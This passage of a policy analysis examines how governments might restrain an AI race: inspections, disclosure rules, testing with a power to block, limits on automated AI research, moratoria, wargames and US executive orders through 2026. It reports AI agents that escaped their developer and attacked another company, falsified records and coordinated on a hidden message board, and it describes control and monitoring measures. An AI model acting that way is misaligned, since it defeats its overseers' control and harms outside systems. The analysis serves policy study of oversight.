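In RAND's model, inspections that detect cheating quickly and reliably enough can make restraint stable even when the danger alone would not. When *c* is 10, a state that secretly races gets 72, compared with 70 for restraint. If the other state discovers this in time to join the race on equal terms, the cheating state gets only 60. Cheating therefore isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery in time is above one in six. When *c* is 5, the chance has to be above 58%.

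Inspections would also be intrusive. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to get access to government contracts and profitable markets. The proposal would help with weapons, but much less with misalignment, since a civilian model can also escape control.

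Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the site to find that out. A limit on computing power would become less useful as developers learned to train strong models with fewer chips.

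Inspectors might have to be careful about what they reveal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a team that learns it is just behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. An inspector could confirm only that a country has stayed within a training limit, and not disclose how good its models are.

Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals accepted limits because they recognised a shared danger. The nuclear treaties are the better model, since several included inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. AI also has far more commercial value than either kind of weapon, so countries would be giving up more by limiting it.

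An agreement could instead reduce the prize for winning. In the example for Tan's model, where a disaster means a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed 40% of the benefits. States would then release the system only when the prize was large enough to justify the risk. A country would probably struggle to make a promise to share credible, because winning would make it strong enough to break the promise. Sharing access to models or medical discoveries during the race would be more convincing than promising to share later.

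### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments said they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical.

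According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement. He also expected them to warn each other directly about serious incidents. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round.

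Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. "Involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, and neither side has proposed a way to check compliance. At the same summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

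An incident channel may prevent a dangerous mistake, though it does little to solve the trust problem at the centre of the models because it doesn't verify restraint. If agents that had escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick, truthful warning from Washington might prevent retaliation, but only if the company had told the government in time. OpenAI took several days to connect the July intrusion to its agents, so a government may have little to report when a warning would help most.

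Exchanging test methods could be more valuable in the long run. If experts in both countries used the same tests to measure the same dangerous behaviour, their governments would be more likely to agree on how large *c* is. The countries could also learn from each other's failures without revealing how to build better models. Safety methods that slow development only a little are worth sharing with a rival, because they make its systems less dangerous to everyone.

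The AI talks depend on a fragile relationship. The November chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Since the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could end them.

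## Policies between full permission and prohibition

The table lists eight measures between full permission and a ban, ordered roughly from lightest to heaviest. A state can adopt several at once, and the heavier ones depend on the lighter ones, because an agency can't decide whether to block a model without knowing what the model can do.

| Measure | Cost if the danger is unreal | Protection if the danger is real | How easily a state can withdraw it | Main ways it fails |
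|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Paperwork, some exposed trade secrets | Earlier warning | Easily | Developers overlook incidents or play them down |
| Public testing capacity | Perhaps $100 million a year | Independent evidence | Easily, but lost expertise takes years to rebuild | Too few staff, too little access |
| Emergency planning | Staff time | Smaller losses from incidents people can contain | Easily | Useless once people have lost control |
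| Liability and audits | Legal, insurance and audit fees | Fewer ordinary accidents | Fairly easily | Damage exceeds what a company owns, auditors please their clients |
| Threshold triggers | Little, unless a harmless model crosses the line | Fast response to dangers people foresaw | Fairly easily, with an expiry date | The line is in the wrong place |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | Delays to useful models | Stops dangerous models that fail the tests | With difficulty | Queues, capture, political misuse |
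| Limits on automated AI research | Somewhat slower progress | Time to study each model before it helps build the next | Fairly easily | Developers relabel their research |
| Moratorium | The gains from better models for as long as it lasts | Stops new dangers from developers who obey | Easily on paper, less so in practice | Rivals continue |

### Disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure laws make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and can protect employees who raise concerns. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes several such American bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential reports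 on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Companies also use models internally for *automated AI research*, in which AI systems design and build their successors. Fist and colleagues note that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

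A reporting duty is of little use if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. In July, a 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI identified the intruding agents as its own would have expired a week after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. A reporting duty therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor agents.

The main drawback of disclosure rules, apart from paperwork, is that they can expose commercial secrets. Fist and colleagues consider this problem manageable and urge companies to reveal how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their internal models are improving. But they think legal duties to publish should focus on how companies manage risk, so a company could still withhold the figures that would best show whether progress is accelerating. Confidential reports to the government could provide much of the missing information.

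### Public testing and emergency plans

A government also needs people who can understand and check the reports. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year, and their institute has proposed a staff of 184. At $84 million a year, CAISI would cover its cost if it prevented one $1 billion incident every twelve years. If the danger turned out not to be real, CAISI's experts could still find weaknesses in software or advise agencies on which AI systems to buy.

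Some CAISI staff would work inside AI companies, and CAISI could pay for some of the companies' safety research. This would give the government much better information but also increase the risk of *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who share a company's offices and help fund its projects may be slow to criticise it. Rotating officials between companies and making them wait before taking jobs at those companies would help.

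Emergency planning prepares officials for an incident that testing failed to prevent. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends written plans for different scenarios, reviews after each incident and regular *tabletop exercises*, in which officials and company staff talk through an imaginary crisis. Preparation is most valuable when damage spreads quickly. If the damage from a swarm of AI agents doubles every day, stopping the swarm three days sooner leaves an eighth of the damage.

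### The case for building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, legal scholars Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate advanced AI without yet restricting it much. They think AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within about ten years and will probably do more good than harm. They also assume that it will eventually need some regulation, that nobody knows when it will arrive or how best to govern it, and that capable institutions take a long time to build.

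Some advocates of an intermediate policy don't trust the market to manage the transition to advanced AI, because competition gives companies reason to spend too little on safety. They also object to the precautionary principle, because it calls for action on uncertain risks without specifying what to regulate. Their alternative includes reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways to share information with allies, and the capacity to test models before release. They also want an agency to be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

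People who disagree about the danger can support these measures, which keep open the option of regulating later. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth doing, since that would justify nearly every proposal. Their plan also depends heavily on assuming that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, and anyone who expects the first transformative system to be fatal has little reason to delay restrictions.

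Fist and colleagues set five criteria for choosing measures. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. It should not systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

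They propose 23 "low-regret" measures that they believe meet these criteria. Besides disclosure and funding for CAISI, the list includes:

- official guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability
- research on ways to verify what other developers and countries are doing
- stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats
- tighter controls on chips and better protection of model weights
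- more electricity and data centres
- joint work with China on managing the risks

Some of these policies are more likely to be regretted than others. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics are useful even if AI research is never automated. But tighter chip controls could provoke China, and more data centres would speed up the development that other measures prepare the government to slow. The institute defends both as ways to extend the American lead and so gain time to manage the risks.

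In November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, CNAS recommended three similar capacities: knowing what AI can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. It argued that managing risk also protects innovation, because a disaster could turn the public against AI. It also asked the White House science office to plan mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

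### If the danger comes fast

Building capacity first works only if the government has time to use it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains how that time could run out. Once AI systems can do the work of leading researchers, companies could run vastly more of them than there are leading human researchers today. Software improvements also don't require new factories, so they could follow one another very quickly.

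Evidence that this has begun is mixed. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own measurements show capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

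To calculate the effect of speed, suppose again that the time between a clear warning and irreversible harm is equally likely to be any length up to a maximum. The table shows how often a government responds in time if the maximum is five years and if it is six months.

| How the government responds | Time needed | In time, if the gap is up to five years | In time, if the gap is up to six months |
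|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a new law | 3 years | 40% | 0% |
| Uses existing powers without a plan | 6 months | 90% | 0% |
| Uses existing powers with a rehearsed plan | 1 month | 98% | 83% |
| Applies an automatic rule | 1 week | over 99% | 96% |

An agency that spotted every danger but had to wait for Congress would be in the first row. Expertise and information are not enough against a fast danger, because some official must already have the legal power to act when the warning comes. Winter and Bullock allow for this by wanting institutions to have flexible powers, but most of the specific measures in all three programmes help governments see danger more than they help them stop it.

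An agency can also misuse a power granted in advance. One safeguard is to let it halt a model for only a limited period, such as 30 days, unless a court extends the order. That gives the agency time to investigate an incident without letting it suppress a company permanently.

### Liability and audits

Under liability law, people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. Legislators don't have to predict which harms will occur, and a developer whose systems cause none pays only for insurance and legal advice. But a victim usually has to show whose agent caused the harm, which is hard if the agent has falsified its records. A company also couldn't pay for a catastrophe, since even the $130 billion that Anthropic held in June would cover only 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss.

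Legislators also have to decide whether a company that follows the safety rules should be immune from lawsuits. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that Amodei wants such companies to remain liable. Keeping them liable is the safer choice while the rules are new, because immunity would remove a reason to fix dangers the rules don't mention.

Audits can find problems before anyone is hurt. An outside expert checks whether a developer protects its models and follows its own safety plan. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments and were paid by the banks selling them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging the industry for them.

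Unlike ordinary auditors, *embedded evaluators* work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Bank regulators similarly station examiners in large banks. An embedded evaluator would have more chances than a visiting auditor to notice a problem that emerges between visits, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

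### Threshold triggers and OpenAI's proposal

A *threshold trigger* is a rule that legislators or an agency set in advance, which takes effect when a model shows a specified capability or behaviour. Fist and colleagues would use one to manage the pace of automated AI research. Officials would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely.

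A rule that slows AI development only if dangerous self-improvement occurs could be a good compromise, because people who think this will never happen should expect the rule never to apply. But the incentives to comply may be too weak for a company that expects to win the race by continuing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary for the blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues also admit they aren't certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly.

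In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI's reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

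OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests, to measure a model's capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different levels of danger.

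Diario TI also reports that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those omissions matter because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome. It says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and common limits would place similar burdens on its rivals. An agreement among companies without a role for government would also let the industry set its own limits. The statement is a useful commitment in principle, but not yet an enforceable policy.

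### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His essay of 30 November turns this into proposals for American law. Amodei sets out five principles, which press reports describe in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
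2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other security risks, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
5. The government could stop a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

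Amodei wants a law because he thinks one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He also has a large financial stake in the rules. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, UA.News reports. It had also begun to follow parts of the plan, so a law would impose on competitors some burdens it had already accepted. But the law would also make Anthropic wait at least four times as long as the 14 days it has adopted voluntarily. Amodei's financial stake is a good reason to have other people write the details, but it doesn't show that the principles are wrong.

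### Testing with a power to block

Giving an agency the power to block models protects people from dangerous models that fail their tests, provided the agency uses it. The power has to cover internal use, because a ban on release would not have prevented the July attack. Amodei has suggested such a power, and Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give it to the federal government and override state AI laws.

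David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that testing backlogs will delay models, that China will overtake the United States, and that the industry will capture the regulator.

His worry about queues is reasonable. Suppose companies submit 18 models a year at random times. In a standard model of queues, the average time in years from submission to decision is

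1 / (models the agency can test in a year − models submitted in a year)

An agency that can test 20 models a year has enough capacity for every model but still takes six months per model on average, while one that can test 30 takes a month. A government that wants to block dangerous models without delaying safe ones therefore has to pay for spare capacity. This is a reason to build the testing agency first.

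Lawmakers can also limit delay by specifying what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials intervene. Under drug law, a company must wait until the agency approves its drug. The merger model is better at preventing needless delay, but the drug model is safer when tests take longer than expected and a release can't be undone.

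Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says rules that only large companies can afford would let those companies write the requirements and shut out newcomers. Rules that applied only to frontier developers would shut out few newcomers. His concern about who writes the rules is more serious, because CNAS finds that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. An agency without its own experts would have to rely on those companies' advice about which tests matter, and each company would recommend tests its own models pass.

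Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. A government might, for example, delay a model because it disliked the model's political answers or the developer's criticism of the president. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative blog post hostile to the plan, notes that blocking would follow a defined administrative process. A good process would limit the agency to a short list of dangers, require it to publish its reasons as far as security allows, and let the developer appeal quickly to a court.

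State laws could still protect people if the federal agency were weak or captured, so Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter. The Senate draft would instead create a single set of rules, which is simpler for companies but riskier if Congress gets the rules wrong.

Rules can also remain after the reason for them has gone. The United States kept strict limits on exports of strong encryption until 2000, although people abroad could already get it elsewhere. Agencies and compliance firms have an interest in keeping rules that give them work, and companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep rules that deter new competitors. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the rule, but a useful rule may lapse because Congress is deadlocked, so a vote well before the deadline would be sensible.

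### Limits on automated AI research

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The period is meant to keep *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models that do the same in turn, from accelerating out of control. People could use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the period.

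The wait would have little effect at today's pace but a large effect if progress became extremely fast. The table shows how many times as long each generation would take if all research stopped during the wait.

| Time to build the next model without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 days | 1.7 times | 4 times | 5.5 times |
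| 5 days | 3.8 times | 13 times | 19 times |

The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research. If the new model would have contributed little anyway, the rule causes almost no delay, so sceptics should expect to lose relatively little from it. One of them is Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* accuses big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

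Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would add about 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful but still short for solving a hard scientific problem.

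The rule would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own waiting period, and many methods that make a model easier to control also make it more capable. A developer could label its work as safety research, or introduce a series of small updates and claim that none advanced the frontier. Embedded evaluators with access to records of how the company uses its computers could catch some of this.

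### A moratorium

A moratorium stops some kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar argues that slowing development isn't enough. Häggström makes the same point by comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than just slow down.

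A ban on superintelligence would give the strongest protection of any measure here if superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable and every country able to build it complied. But nobody can tell from a training plan whether the resulting model will be too powerful to control. In practice, an enforceable ban would therefore have to start well below superintelligence, with officials either prohibiting something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, or stopping developers at an earlier warning sign.

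A poorly targeted ban could do a lot of harm while providing little protection. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Fist and colleagues object that it would slow research but also stop people from using new computing power to solve other problems. Developers could shift more of their existing computers from serving customers to training models, so the moratorium might affect users more than frontier research.

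Legislators can repeal a ban with one vote, but few would want the blame if a disaster followed. Ending the ban could also be dangerous, because if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during it, the first models afterward might be far more capable than the last ones before it. A condition for lifting the ban, such as reliable tests for loss of control, is therefore better than a fixed end date, if it can be met. OpenAI has accepted a similar principle, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that hands over control of humanity's future.

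### How 24 experts rated the measures

RAND's survey of 24 American experts is one of the few attempts to compare such measures systematically. It was a *Delphi study*, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and members can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The panel considered whether each category of measure would be a desirable and feasible way to make developers reduce the risk of catastrophe.

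| Overall rating | Categories |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks, voluntary safety standards |
| Uncertain desirability and feasibility | Most of the 11 categories |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards, government restrictions on particular actors |

The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. RAND suggests starting with steps that don't need federal action, such as organised disclosure programmes and *legal safe harbours*, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for dangers in good faith.

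The ranking favours light measures, but it doesn't show that they prevent more harm. A strict rule that would work well can still rate badly because Congress probably won't pass it. The panel was small. It answered in January and February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's chief executive asked for mandatory testing, so its judgements about feasibility may be out of date. However, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any strict bill would still have to survive a presidential veto.

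The experts' doubts about whether strict rules are desirable hold up better, because the July attack did not make regulators more competent or harder to capture. But the experts' preference for voluntary standards is hard to accept for the worst risks, because a developer can abandon such standards just when following them becomes expensive, and one developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

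## How governments have weighed the choice

Governments rarely publish the reasoning behind their AI decisions, so some of the evidence about how officials think comes from games. In these games, researchers give officials and experts an imaginary crisis and record what they ask for, what they decide and where they disagree.

### Officials in an imaginary crisis

RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which 10 to 16 people play the US president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025. A cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled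 AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could ruin its chance to respond correctly in the second. Players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

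The players lacked most of the tools they asked for. They had no quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner, shut down only selected machines, or communicate over networks the agents might control. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. Many thought that by the second stage an effective response might be nearly impossible. They found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

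A second RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, comes closer to the choice between precaution and permission. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. The players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The two groups disagreed about two parts of RAND's race model, the size of the danger and the value of winning, and had no agreed way to estimate either.

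### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about the AI race. Usually, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

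In these games, governments usually reacted to problems after companies had created them. Some took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. At the end of the game, when a team was ready to deploy an AI system that would transform society, the facilitator almost always offered the team the option to delay because of safety concerns. No team chose to delay, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

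Governments were slow to act partly because of the game's design. The designers made AI progress faster than they themselves expected and wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the design, because delay was an explicit option. But the teams had victory conditions to meet and little time, and no real people suffered when the final dice roll went badly. Real companies have sometimes chosen to delay. Anthropic held Mythos back for months, although that model was far weaker than the systems at the end of the game.

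### How far a game can stand for a decision

Neither set of games used a representative sample of government officials. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in Robot Insurgency, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current or former officials. Intelligence Rising drew its players mainly from students, think tanks, AI companies and conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Its three facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

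Robot Insurgency also begins after the harm, so it can't show whether the same people would have taken a precaution beforehand. RAND chose this starting point because it expects American AI policy to develop mainly through crises. The games are best at revealing missing plans, as when a player asks for a shutdown procedure and learns that none exists. They are much worse at predicting what a president will do, partly because the players in RAND's simulated meeting faced no pressure from technology executives.

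### The American turn of 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It covered misalignment directly, since its definition of a potentially dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. But it was a light precaution because it didn't require anyone to obtain approval.

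Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed an order, reproduced in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, that described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". No new evidence had shown that the models were safer. The policy changed because voters had elected a government that was more concerned about restricting AI unnecessarily.

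In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with Trump's statement that unchallenged technological dominance was "a national security imperative". The administration treated losing the AI race as the main risk, but it also acknowledged others by calling for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control.

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. His stated reason was that 50 different sets of rules would burden start-ups most. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply unless a court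 or Congress intervened.

### Mythos and the order that Trump cancelled

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for public release, and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million security programme that gave partners early access. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model.

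Mythos changed the administration's position because it made the danger concrete. It found weaknesses in the software banks used every day. According to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026), the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April. Lee presents this as part of a longer quarrel with Anthropic, which was also in a legal fight with the government over a Pentagon contract. Whatever the motive, a government committed to a permissive policy had restricted access to a frontier model without having passed any law on frontier models.

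Officials then drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily let the government study new models for up to 90 days before release. The draft had no penalties or licences. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends secret networks, would run classified tests. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former official who said that agencies had previously relied on companies to explain their models and now felt able to test them independently.

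Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the ceremony, but cancelled a few hours beforehand. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks against the draft. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. In public, Trump said that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

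The stated reason is hard to reconcile with the draft, since a voluntary review couldn't delay a company that declined to take part. Trump may have feared that companies would feel unable to refuse, or that the review would later become compulsory. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is the same as losing ground to China. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop said the administration also faced a political difficulty, because it had campaigned hard against "guardrails" and had no other word for the tests it now wanted.

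### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, without a ceremony, Trump signed a very similar order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is narrower than many descriptions of it. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

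The order therefore addresses the misuse of models but not what they might do on their own initiative. A model that often deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify for review. This focus matches officials' alarm just before the order that Mythos could be used as a weapon. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month.

The White House said "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," arguing that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction, but he worried that the NSA's discretion would let the government punish companies it disliked. Democratic senator Mark Warner also welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled a year earlier. Warner is right about testing, although the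 new version requires less than Biden's did because developers can decline.

### The September accord

The July attack and similar disclosures from Anthropic put unintended AI behaviour on the federal agenda. By mid-September, Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call for slower development. Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and had repeatedly called them a hoax, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

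On 29 September he nevertheless signed a one-page accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and board review. They also promised to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". The accord came almost three years after Biden's order, which also addressed AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

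The accord is weaker than its list of controls suggests, because it gives the government no way to enforce the companies' promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the administration had moved away from the government reviews it introduced in June, even as concern about safety was rising. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president defended working with companies rather than regulating them.

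On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high". The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

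### The November elections

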